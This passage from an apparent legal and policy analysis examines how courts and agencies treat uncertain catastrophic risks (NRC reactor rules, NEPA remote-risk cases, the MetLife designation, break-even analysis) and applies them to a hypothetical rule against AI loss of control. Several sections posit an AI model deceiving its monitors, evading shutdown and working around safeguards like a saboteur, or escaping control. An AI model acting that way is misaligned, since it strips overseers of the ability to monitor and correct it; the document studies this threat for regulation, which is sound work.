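The provision on adequate protection does not mention cost, though Congress had explicitly called for cost-benefit analysis in other statutes, as far back as the Flood Control Act of 1936. Judge Mikva also quoted the Senate report on the 1954 version of the Act, which warned that the technology posed "grave threats to the very existence of civilization". The NRC's predecessor had reasoned in 1973 that a plant is no safer because people need its electricity. Judge Williams agreed with the result but declined to join the discussion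 of adequate protection because he thought the parties did not dispute it. In 1988 the NRC issued a new rule that keeps cost out of decisions on adequate protection, and the rule survived another court challenge.

The judges followed the Benzene plurality in holding that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. They left the NRC to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a weakness in the two-tier scheme. Commissioners who are not allowed to mention cost can still call protection adequate because they know that reducing the risk would be expensive, and a reader of their decision could not tell. Still, the rule prevents a company from arguing openly that it should be allowed to run an unsafe plant because safety costs too much.

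If Congress used the same words in an AI statute, the example rule's $1 billion annual cost would be irrelevant to any part of the rule needed for adequate protection. Developers would argue instead that their systems were already safe enough, and the agency would need some idea of how safe a system had to be.

### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC came closest to answering that question in its safety goals, issued in trial form in 1983 and in final form in 1986. The trial version, as the Third Circuit (1989) described it in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, called for the likelihood of a large-scale core melt to be less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The final version focused on the risk to people living nearby. For someone living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people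 in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC put Americans' ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, which puts the limit on prompt deaths at about 5 in 10 million a year.

The example rule looks much stronger by that measure than it did under the Benzene decision. If the annual probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, each American's chance of dying in it is about 3 in a million a year, roughly six times the NRC's limit for prompt deaths. If the probability is 1 in 1,000,000, the individual risk is less than a hundredth of the limit. The risk equals the limit at an annual probability of about 1 in 6,000, which is well inside the range that the experts dispute.

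The comparison is limited because the NRC's goals apply to one plant and its neighbours, and are targets for the agency, not legal requirements for companies. In 1983 the NRC declined to write numerical limits for severe accidents into its regulations because it doubted that anyone could verify with enough confidence that a plant met them. It continued to rely on what it calls defence in depth, which combines preventing accidents, siting plants away from densely populated areas and preparing for emergencies, so that safety does not depend on any one estimate. The shutdown procedure in the example rule has a similar purpose.

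### How engineers estimate the risk of a core melt

Engineers produce such numbers through probabilistic risk assessment. They begin with a list of events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event, they draw a tree that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and they follow every path to its end. They estimate the chance of failure at each branch from records of how often that type of pump fails to start or valve sticks. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of one accident sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a melted core gives the plant's estimated core-melt frequency.

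Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, that each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 50 attempts, and that when both fail, operators restore power too late one time in five. If the generators fail independently, the core melts about once in 125,000 years. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both generators, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, the core melts more often than once in 25,000 years. The estimate depends heavily on how often safety systems fail together.

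The best-known assessment, the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A later review found "enormous possibilities for error" in such estimates, as the Third Circuit put it, and the reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, when American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. An accident that early is a reason to doubt the estimate of 1 in 20,000, though it does not disprove it.

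An event tree for AI loss of control could trace how a model acts against its operators' intentions, monitoring misses it, containment and shutdown fail, and the harm grows into a catastrophe. But nobody has a reliable list of the ways such an accident could begin, or failure rates for monitoring and shutdown systems across many years of similar use. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can use records from decades of running nearly identical pumps. The UK government's test of Claude Mythos 5 gives a number for part of one branch, but it applies to one model in one artificial setting, and developers replace their models within months.

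The branches would also be hard to treat as independent. Unlike a failing pump, a model might actively work to defeat the remaining safeguards. If it could deceive its monitors, it might also be able to avoid shutdown, so both safeguards could fail for the same reason. An agency could still use an event tree to organise expert judgement and find weak safeguards, but it would be vulnerable in court if it multiplied guesses and presented the product as a measured risk.

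### Buried waste and the frontiers of science

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court considered how much an agency may simplify a risk like this. Every reactor produces waste that stays dangerous for a very long time. The NRC expected the government to bury it in a salt formation several hundred metres underground, and told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would escape after the site was sealed. The boards could not reconsider this "zero release" assumption when licensing a particular plant.

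The NRC admitted that the assumption was uncertain. Water could get into the waste repository after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging, and the evidence that a suitable site would be found was only "tentative but favorable". The D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRC because it had kept this uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–0.

Justice O'Connor first pointed out that the NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose, not to choose a burial site or disposal method, which separate programmes were working on. The assumption was also one entry in a long table of environmental effects, and the NRC had deliberately made other entries pessimistic. It assumed, for instance, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. Finally, the NRC was making predictions within its special expertise "at the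 frontiers of science", where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential". O'Connor cited both the Benzene plurality and Marshall's dissent in support of this deference.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, writes that the Supreme Court has let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. Those circumstances were quite favourable to the NRC. Its opponents did not contest its judgement that the waste would probably stay put. The NRC had published the uncertainties, and its staff had modelled a release of the waste by water and found the consequences insignificant. The Court therefore did not consider a case in which an agency had left the consequences out of its analysis.

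Deference would protect an agency that predicted a serious risk of loss of control of AI, or one that predicted a negligible risk, as long as the agency had disclosed the uncertainty and explained its choice. It would help less if the agency had little experience with AI, because O'Connor tied deference to special expertise. This deference concerns scientific predictions, so it would not help an agency that lacked statutory authority for its rule.

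### When an agency may call a risk remote

NEPA does not require agencies to study risks that are "remote and speculative". In the 1970s, the NRC's predecessor used this idea to leave the worst reactor accidents out of its environmental studies, and courts allowed this. The NRC began to include those accidents after the Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island, but in 1985 it decided not to review individual plants for design changes that would make the accidents less harmful.

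A citizens' group challenged that decision in a case about the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia. The group wanted the NRC to consider options such as filtered vents, which release pressure from a damaged reactor while trapping much of the radioactive material. The NRC's lawyers replied that severe accidents were too remote to need study. The Third Circuit ruled against the NRC in 1989 because the agency itself had never found this. Its staff had written only that the likelihood was "small and comparable to that of other reactors". As in State Farm, lawyers could not supply a reason that the agency had not given. The judges also doubted that the NRC could have defended such a finding, since it had spent $50 million studying severe accidents and required evacuation plans for them.

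The NRC had treated severe accidents as much the same problem at every plant. The judges answered that risk equals the likelihood of an event multiplied by the severity of its consequences. NRC staff expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000, so an equally likely accident would pose a much greater risk there than at an isolated plant. The NRC therefore could not settle the question for all plants in a general policy statement. In August 1989 it published the missing study in a supplement to its *Final Environmental Statement related to the operation of Limerick Generating Station* (1989).

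The D.C. Circuit went further in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), throwing out two conclusions the NRC had reached in 2010. The first was that a permanent site for nuclear waste would be available "when necessary", and the second was that spent fuel could safely stay at a plant for 60 years after the plant's licence expired, up from 30. The country still had no permanent site, nor even a prospective one, and spent fuel was accumulating in pools at the plants.

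The NRC had found "reasonable assurance" that a permanent site would be built, but the judges thought this fell far short of showing that failure was remote. The NRC therefore had to study what would happen if no site were ever built. It had also reasoned that earlier leaks from the pools had done negligible harm to health. The judges replied that this was little evidence about future leaks, since the earlier ones might have been harmless because of local conditions "or even sheer luck". They found the NRC's promise to keep inspecting the pools equally unconvincing.

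Spent fuel can catch fire if its pool loses water. The NRC studied the probability of this in some detail and found it very low, but did not examine the consequences. Its opponents argued that any probability above remote required a full environmental impact statement, the long form of study under NEPA. The court rejected both positions. It held that an agency must examine the consequences as well as the probability, unless the risk is so remote that its probability is effectively zero. If the agency then finds the expected harm insignificant, it can skip the full statement, and courts will give that finding considerable deference.

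While it redid the work, the NRC held back final decisions for about two years on reactor licences that depended on these findings. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new study.

No court has said what number counts as effectively zero. The low estimate in the example rule, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, would be a plausible candidate if only a few people were at risk. But an agency following the D.C. Circuit's method would have to set out the expected deaths at both the low and the high estimate before calling the risk insignificant. It also could not dismiss the risk because the AI break-ins of 2026 killed nobody. The same reasoning does not support treating those break-ins as proof that a disaster is coming, because harmless incidents are weak evidence of how bad later ones will be.

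### Terrorist attacks and risks that nobody can quantify

An agency can use the D.C. Circuit's method only if it has a probability to multiply by the consequences. Courts disagree about what NEPA requires when an agency has no such probability, mostly in cases about deliberate attacks.

In the Limerick case, the NRC had also left out sabotage, saying that no existing method could estimate its likelihood. The Third Circuit accepted this because the citizens' group had not proposed a workable method. An expert had pointed to at least 11 acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981, but the NRC considered that insufficient, and the majority deferred to the agency. One judge dissented, saying he could find no statute, regulation or case that let the NRC ignore a risk because it could not be quantified.

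His view prevailed in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel in steel and concrete casks at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. Local residents asked the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA does not require "worst-case" analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

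The judges found all four reasons unreasonable. They thought it inconsistent for the NRC to call attacks remote while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against them. They gave little weight to the lack of a probability, because the NRC could still examine likely methods of attack, the site's weak points and the radiation that each kind of attack might release. In 1983 the NRC had itself recommended expert judgement, in numbers or in words, for accidents with little data, and had named sabotage as an example. The residents were asking about the range of likely effects, not the worst imaginable one. The need for secrecy might justify changing the procedure, but it did not justify skipping the study.

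When the Oyster Creek plant applied to run for another 20 years, the New Jersey environment department similarly asked the NRC to study an attack by aircraft. The Third Circuit refused to require the study in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), for two independent reasons. It held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's action, and that renewing a licence was not closely enough connected to a terrorist's decision to attack. It also noted that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that an attack would release no more radiation than one of those. New Jersey had offered no evidence against that conclusion and no better way to analyse the risk.

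Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called the causation ruling troubling because the judges had not considered or even acknowledged NEPA's purposes. NEPA is meant to make agencies think about harm before they act, which seems as useful for an attack as for an accident. In the ruling's favor, the NRC has no control over terrorists, and the likelihood of an attack depends on politics far outside its work. The Ninth Circuit's point about inconsistency is also weaker than it looks, since people sensibly guard against events they think unlikely. Its answer on quantification is more convincing, because knowing what an attack would do to the casks is useful even to someone who cannot estimate its likelihood. The Third Circuit did not hold otherwise in 2009, because it relied on a study that already covered the consequences.

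AI loss of control would resemble a reactor accident in that the danger would come from the system the agency had approved, so the chain of causes would be shorter than one that runs through a terrorist's free choice. But an AI system that works around its safeguards behaves more like a saboteur than a worn valve, and failure records would be a poor guide to what it might do. An agency's opponents could use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to demand an analysis even without a probability estimate, but the Limerick ruling suggests that they should propose a method for it.

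### What a duty to study would add

A challenger who wins one of these cases gets a better study and often little more, because an agency that has studied a risk properly may then accept it. After the Diablo Canyon ruling, the NRC wrote a supplementary assessment of terrorist attack, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The same precedent required the Navy to consider an attack when it planned to redevelop a site in downtown San Diego, and the Ninth Circuit found its analysis sufficient in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016). A study can still change a decision by giving officials or the public information they lacked, and the delay can be expensive, as it was after the New York case.

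NEPA would apply to AI only in unusual cases. It covers only federal actions, so it excludes a company's own decision to release a model. If a federal agency licensed frontier models, challengers would have to connect the licence to a change in the physical environment. That might be possible for a catastrophe involving an engineered pathogen but would be harder for one involving financial systems. Courts would also defer more to the agency than they did to the NRC in 2006 or 2012, because the Supreme Court narrowed review of environmental studies in *Seven County* (2025).

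Such a suit would be more likely to challenge a repeal of the example rule than the rule itself, which is meant to reduce the risk. Opponents of the repeal could argue that the agency had to study the danger that repeal would restore. They would probably add an APA claim, which does not require an environmental effect. If the agency had justified the repeal by saying that a catastrophe was improbable, without considering how many people it could kill, opponents could cite State Farm and argue that the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem.

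## MetLife and the likelihood of a financial crisis

In 2016 a federal trial judge in Washington ruled against financial regulators who had assumed that MetLife, the largest American life insurer, was in serious financial trouble, and had analysed the resulting damage without asking how likely the trouble was. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit had faulted the NRC for the reverse, estimating how likely a spent-fuel fire was without examining its consequences.

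### The statute and the 2014 designation

During the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at nonbank financial companies, such as the insurer AIG, spread through the financial system. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. The Council may place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Secretary, agree. After this step, called designation, the company must meet requirements on capital, ready cash and risk management, and must plan for its own orderly closure.

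The Council can designate a company if either "material financial distress" at the company or the company's size, connections or mix of activities "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Congress listed ten factors for the Council to consider, such as how much the company has borrowed and who already regulates it, and added any other "risk-related factors" that the Council deems appropriate. It set no minimum probability and did not mention the cost to the company.

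In 2012, after public comment, the Council published guidance on how it would use this power. It would look at a company's size, its links to other firms and how easily others could replace its services to judge how much damage its distress would do. It would look at borrowing, reliance on short-term funding and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. It would find a threat only if the disruption to finance would be severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy.

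The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material, and in December 2014 the Council voted 9–1 to designate it, relying only on the distress ground. The Council's roughly 300-page explanation described two ways the damage could spread. MetLife's creditors and business partners could lose money, or MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell and hurt other firms with similar holdings. The Council said that neither the Act nor its own guidance required it to evaluate how likely distress was, and argued that such a requirement would set an "unduly high and falsely precise threshold".

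### Why the court rescinded it

MetLife sued and won. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Collyer found the designation arbitrary and capricious for three reasons, two of which concerned the Council's own guidance.

The Council had said in 2012 that it would assess vulnerability to distress, but in 2014 it said that all six of its categories were meant only to assess the effects of distress. Fox requires an agency to acknowledge and justify such a change, but the Council insisted in its decision, in its briefs and in court that nothing had changed. Its lawyers tried to distinguish vulnerability from likelihood, and Collyer rejected the distinction because the guidance described heavily indebted companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable". This seems a weak basis for finding a commitment to estimate probabilities. But her main point does not depend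 on that finding, because the Council had not assessed MetLife's vulnerability to distress in any form. She also did not decide whether the "falsely precise" argument would have been a good reason for changing the guidance. The Council had made that argument in a dispute about the statute, and its lawyers offered it as a reason for a change only at oral argument.

The Council had also not shown that the damage would be significant. It added up what others had at stake in MetLife and repeatedly said that they "could" suffer losses, but Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For instance, the Council said that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security could lose money, without estimating how much. MetLife wanted it to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could take if the company did not pay. The Council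 replied that creditors might sell the collateral and push down prices, so collateral would reduce the danger of losses to creditors only by increasing the danger of falling prices. Collyer noted that the Council had quantified neither danger.

Finally, the Council had deliberately ignored the cost to MetLife, which the company put at billions of dollars. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that designated insurers would have to meet, so nobody could calculate the cost exactly. But the Council had said in its decision that it had no duty to consider cost, not that it was too early to do so.

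### Michigan v. EPA and the word "appropriate"

Collyer's ruling on cost relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA over limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Congress had told the EPA to regulate these emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding, although it expected compliance to cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a value on only some of the benefits of cutting the toxic emissions, worth $4 million to $6 million a year. Cuts in other pollutants would be worth tens of billions more, but the EPA had not relied on them in deciding to regulate.

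Justice Scalia reasoned that "appropriate" is a broad term that naturally includes all the relevant factors, and that agencies have long treated cost as one of them. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought it was enough that the EPA had considered cost later, when it set the limits. The majority answered that the EPA had called cost irrelevant to the decision to regulate, and had not said it would consider cost later.

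An agency can meet this duty without a formal cost-benefit analysis. Scalia let the EPA decide how to account for cost, and did not require it to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage. An agency could therefore describe a benefit it cannot measure and explain why it justifies the cost. The duty also depends on the rest of the statute. The Court distinguished an older provision that tells the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", under which the agency may not consider cost. Courts had likewise refused to let OSHA weigh costs against benefits where its statute says "feasible", or let the NRC consider cost in deciding what "adequate protection" requires.

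Dodd-Frank gives weaker support for a duty to consider cost than the power plant provision did, because its word "appropriate" describes the extra risk-related factors that the Council may choose to consider, not the decision to designate. Collyer still required the Council to consider cost. She accepted the argument that cost can itself be a risk-related factor, since billions of dollars in new expenses might make MetLife more likely to get into financial trouble. The Council had never answered that argument. It is a good reason to make the Council consider whether supervision would weaken the company, but a less convincing reason to make it weigh all the costs against all the benefits. Yet Collyer also faulted the Council because nobody could tell whether the designation did "significantly more harm than good". The Council had cited several D.C. Circuit decisions for the rule that agencies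 need no cost-benefit analysis unless Congress asks for one, but Collyer suggested that this rule might no longer hold after *Michigan*.

### Judging a company by severity alone

The Council's best defence starts with the statute's wording. Congress asked whether distress at a company "could" threaten the country, which assumes that the distress has occurred. American regulators similarly rate a dam's hazard by the harm its failure would do, whatever the dam's condition, and inspectors generally visit high-hazard dams more often. Designation likewise puts a company under closer supervision without closing it down.

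Requiring regulators to estimate the probability that a company will fail could also defeat the purpose of the law. Large insurers seldom fail, so an honest estimate will nearly always be low, and it may still be low when failure is near. AIG kept a double-A credit rating until the day before the government rescued it in September 2008. By the time regulators can show that a company will probably fail, it may be too late for new capital requirements to help. Announcing such a finding could even cause the failure by frightening creditors into withdrawing their money.

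This defence, however, gives the Council no way to tell a fragile large company from a sound one. If severity were enough, the Council could designate almost any company whose collapse would do serious damage, however carefully it was run. The Benzene plurality worried similarly about an agency that could act on every trace of every carcinogen. Supervision also does very little for the public if the company was never likely to fail. A rough judgement of vulnerability, without a number, seems a reasonable compromise, and it is about what the Council had promised in 2012. The defence does not excuse the missing loss estimates either, because an agency that relies on severity alone has more reason to show how severe the damage would be.

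### Four versions of the guidance

Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the government promised to appeal. It did, but in January 2018, under a new president, it agreed with MetLife to drop the case. The D.C. Circuit never ruled on the designation, and its 2017 decision in the same litigation concerned only public access to sealed documents.

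In December 2019 the Council adopted much of what MetLife had argued for. It committed to assess the likelihood of distress, to designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, and to turn to individual companies only if it could not get existing regulators to deal with risky activities across the industry. In November 2023, under another president, it removed all three commitments. It also lowered the threshold for a threat from events that could cause "severe damage" to the economy to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. Unlike in 2014, it made these changes openly.

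The Council then reversed course again. Staff briefed its members on the guidance in December 2025 (FSOC, 2025), and in March 2026 the members voted unanimously to propose a new version. The proposal would restore the likelihood assessment, the comparison of costs and benefits, and the higher threshold (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described it as generally reinstating the 2019 guidance. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed it in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

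The Council would assess likelihood assuming a weak economy and stress across the whole financial industry. It would estimate a probability from market prices and company accounts where possible, and otherwise compare the company with others that had got into trouble. It would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely", because companies fail unpredictably. This answers part of the objection that a probability test would stop the Council from acting until too late. The Council still conceded that crises can come from combinations of events with no clear precedent, and that the extra analysis might delay a needed designation.

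The proposal was not yet final on 30 July 2026, when CIGFO, a group of inspectors general who oversee the financial agencies, published its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the Treasury's account of the Council's September meeting, mentions a vote on the budget but none on the guidance.

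These reversals have had little visible effect on companies. The inspectors general found that the Council had not selected any company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The Council's committee on designations never met in that time, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted that the Council had designated no company in more than a decade. Since removing the likelihood test in 2023 did not lead to a designation, the test cannot be the only obstacle. Because there have been no new designations, no court has reviewed one under any version of the guidance issued after the 2012 version.

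### Assuming that a model escapes

Treasury staff briefed the Council on the work of its AI working group in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). But the Council could not designate an ordinary AI developer, because a company is eligible only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. Suppose instead that Congress let an AI agency regulate developers whose loss of control over a model "could" threaten public safety, and that the agency issued the example rule.

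If the agency assumed that a model had escaped and analysed only the damage, it would report a million deaths whether it accepted the experts' lowest or highest probability of escape, although the expected toll is a thousand times larger at the highest. Developers would object, largely correctly, that the agency had repeated the step that Collyer rejected. But she rejected it because the Council had promised to assess vulnerability and then denied abandoning the promise. She did not hold that Dodd-Frank itself required a likelihood assessment, and she did not demand a numerical estimate. An AI agency could therefore distinguish its case from MetLife's if it announced at the outset that it would judge by severity alone and explained why.

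The agency could also point out that one district judge's reading of one statute does not bind other courts. But State Farm does bind them, and developers could argue under it that likelihood is an important aspect of the problem. The agency would be safer if it assessed likelihood in words, as the Council now proposes to do when it has no reliable figure. The agency could ask what a more capable model might do if monitoring were weak, and use the 2026 break-ins as evidence. The Council can assess likelihood more easily because many financial companies have failed and analysts can study what they had in common.

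The agency would also have to explain the damage better than the Council did. A list of the hospitals, banks and power companies that use a model would show who might be hurt, as did the Council's total of everyone with money at stake in MetLife, but not how an escaped model would hurt them or how many people would die. The agency would have to trace the steps from escape to mass death and allow for backups, manual controls and other defences, much as MetLife wanted the Council to allow for collateral. If it thought those defences would fail, it would have to say why.

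If the statute told the agency to regulate where "appropriate", the agency would probably also have to address the rule's cost of $1 billion a year. Developers might argue that this cost would itself make loss of control more likely, by taking engineers away from safety research or helping less careful foreign competitors. The agency might have good answers, but it would need to put them in the record before issuing the rule.

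## Executive Order 12866 and break-even analysis

Before developers could challenge the example rule in court, the agency would have to get it through White House review. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993 and every president since has kept in force, sets the terms of that review. It requires an agency to tell OIRA the expected costs and benefits of a major rule. The benefits are hard to estimate when the rule is meant to prevent something that has never happened. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security officials addressed this problem by calculating how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost.

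### What agencies submit and what OIRA can do

OIRA reviews only "significant" rules, which include those that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, interfere with another agency's work, or raise novel legal or policy issues. President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump has since revoked Biden's changes (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). The example rule costs ten times the $100 million threshold, and a first attempt to regulate loss of control would raise novel issues whatever it cost.

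For any significant rule, the agency must send OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For a rule as expensive as this one, it must also supply the underlying analysis, quantify the costs and benefits as far as feasible, and explain why it prefers the rule to reasonable alternatives, which here might include voluntary testing or making developers liable for damage.

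OIRA then has 90 days to review the draft. Its parent, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), can extend the review once by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for more time, with no stated limit. The agency generally may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes or the time runs out. OIRA can return a draft for reconsideration if it explains in writing which part of the order it is relying on. An agency head who disagrees can take the dispute to the President, but few would want to, so an agency has good reason to accept OIRA's changes or request an extension instead. After publishing the rule, the agency must tell the public which changes OIRA suggested.

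President Reagan's 1981 order allowed agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, 2026). In Executive Order 12866, President Clinton asked instead for a "reasoned determination" that the benefits "justify" the costs, and acknowledged that some of each are difficult to quantify. An agency may therefore decide that a benefit it cannot put a dollar value on justifies costs of $1 billion a year, as long as it explains why. A conflicting statute overrides the order, so OSHA must still follow the word "feasible" in its statute even if OIRA objects to the resulting costs and benefits.

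No one can sue to enforce the order. Clinton wrote that it was meant only to improve the government's internal management and created no rights against the United States. The President enforces it through his authority over the officials who run the agencies. The analysis can still matter in court, because the agency has to publish it and a judge will read it as part of the record. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit held that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on that analysis. A year earlier, it had struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on corporate elections because of poor economic analysis, although a statute also required that agency to consider economic effects. An agency that invents a probability to satisfy OIRA may therefore have to defend it in court.

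### Body scanners and Secure Flight

Break-even analysis lets an agency avoid inventing one. The agency estimates what the rule costs and how much damage one disaster would do, then works out how much the rule would have to reduce the chance of a disaster:

required yearly reduction in probability = annual cost ÷ loss from one disaster

If a security rule costs $200 million a year and an attack would cost $2 billion, then to break even the rule must lower the annual chance of an attack by 10 percentage points, or prevent an average of one attack every ten years.

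The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used this method for airport body scanners. It started installing them in 2008 because metal detectors miss explosives that contain no metal. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit ordered it to go through notice and comment. TSA's 2013 proposal contained no break-even analysis. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that TSA had not estimated how much the scanners reduced the probability of a successful attack, and had relied instead on "unsubstantiated claims, anecdotal evidence, and broad reference to classified reports".

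TSA estimated in its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), that the scanners would cost about $205 million a year and would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. Those intervals imply losses of about $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. These loss figures cover only the major direct losses, as GAO, the congressional audit office, pointed out. Counting the wider economic damage would make the scanners easier to justify. The result also depends on the cost estimate. In 2013, before it recalculated staff time, TSA had estimated the cost at $296 million a year, and at that cost the scanners would have had to prevent one attack every 3.6 to 16 years.

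Another TSA rule shows how much a break-even analysis depends on the choice of disaster. Under the Secure Flight programme, airlines send passengers' details before departure to the government, which checks them against watch lists. After reviewing the proposal, OIRA (2007) wrote to the department that the least costly attack TSA had considered was more costly than the most costly one in a similar rule for international flights, although the two rules were meant to stop nearly identical attacks. OIRA asked for at least one less costly scenario that overlapped with the other rule.

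TSA's 2008 final rule, *Secure Flight Program*, cost roughly $290 million to $383 million a year, according to GAO. At the higher figure, the programme would have to prevent one attack every 2.6 years to break even if an attack is assumed to cost $1 billion, but only one every 26 years if it is assumed to cost $10 billion.

A reader could easily misinterpret "one attack every 23.5 years," because these intervals count only the attacks that the rule prevents, and a security measure rarely prevents all of them. If body scanners stopped only one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, such attacks would have to come ten times as often for the scanners to break even, or once every six months to 2.4 years.

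### The example rule at $13 million a life

To apply the formula to the example rule, the agency needs a dollar figure for the deaths. Agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, which is close to the figures some agencies have recently used.

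At $13 million each, one million deaths amount to a loss of $13 trillion. The rule costs $1 billion a year, so it must reduce the annual probability of the catastrophe by:

$1 billion ÷ $13 trillion = 1/13,000, or about 0.00008.

Whether the rule can do that depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Annual risk without the rule | Yearly value of removing all of it | Share the rule must remove to break even |
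|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | about 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | about 77% |
| 1 in 13,000 | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $13 million | impossible |

The rule's benefits would exceed its costs at the high estimate even if testing and shutdown procedures usually failed, but at the low estimate its costs would be about 77 times its benefits even if it worked perfectly. The 1 in 10,000 risk in the table is roughly the weighted average of the two estimates if the high one has a 10% chance of being right and the low one has a 90% chance.

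The calculation treats a million deaths in one disaster as a million times as bad as one death and ignores all other damage. The 2023 revision of the White House's instructions on cost-benefit analysis, since withdrawn, would have given agencies more room to depart from the first assumption.

### What the calculation settles

A break-even figure can settle a dispute when all the experts' estimates fall on the same side of it. If every expert put the annual risk below 1 in 13,000, the example rule would fail on these values, and the experts would not need to agree on the exact probability. Here the estimates run from far above the threshold to far below it, so the calculation cannot settle the dispute, but it does narrow it. Officials can stop debating whether the risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 3,000 and concentrate on whether it is well above 1 in 13,000 and how much of it the rule would remove.

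Critics object that an agency can publish the threshold without estimating whether the rule will meet it. TSA calculated how many attacks the scanners had to prevent to break even, but described their actual benefit only in words, as a reduction in risk and a deterrent. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* examines the assumptions hidden in the department's break-even analyses and suggests ways to move towards explicit estimates. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues more broadly that officials concentrated on worst cases and neglected probability, and concludes that the increase in domestic security spending, more than $1 trillion in the decade after 2001, was excessive.

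Break-even analysis is vulnerable to worst-case thinking, because assuming a larger disaster always lowers the threshold. If the AI agency assumed that the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans instead of one million, the threshold would fall from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 4.4 million, and the rule would break even at the experts' lowest probability if it removed about a quarter of the risk. But the experts gave their probabilities for a catastrophe that kills a million people, and presumably think the larger one is less likely. An agency that changed the death toll would have to ask them for new probabilities. It should report the threshold for several sizes of disaster, each with its own range of probabilities.

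One argument for break-even analysis is that the alternative may be a made-up number. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* found the available data and methods inadequate for estimating the benefits of a rule on travel documents at land borders, so it combined break-even analysis with a model of terrorism risk. Officials can then compare the break-even threshold with the modelled risk, but the result depends on the model's accuracy, and nobody has a comparable model for loss of control.

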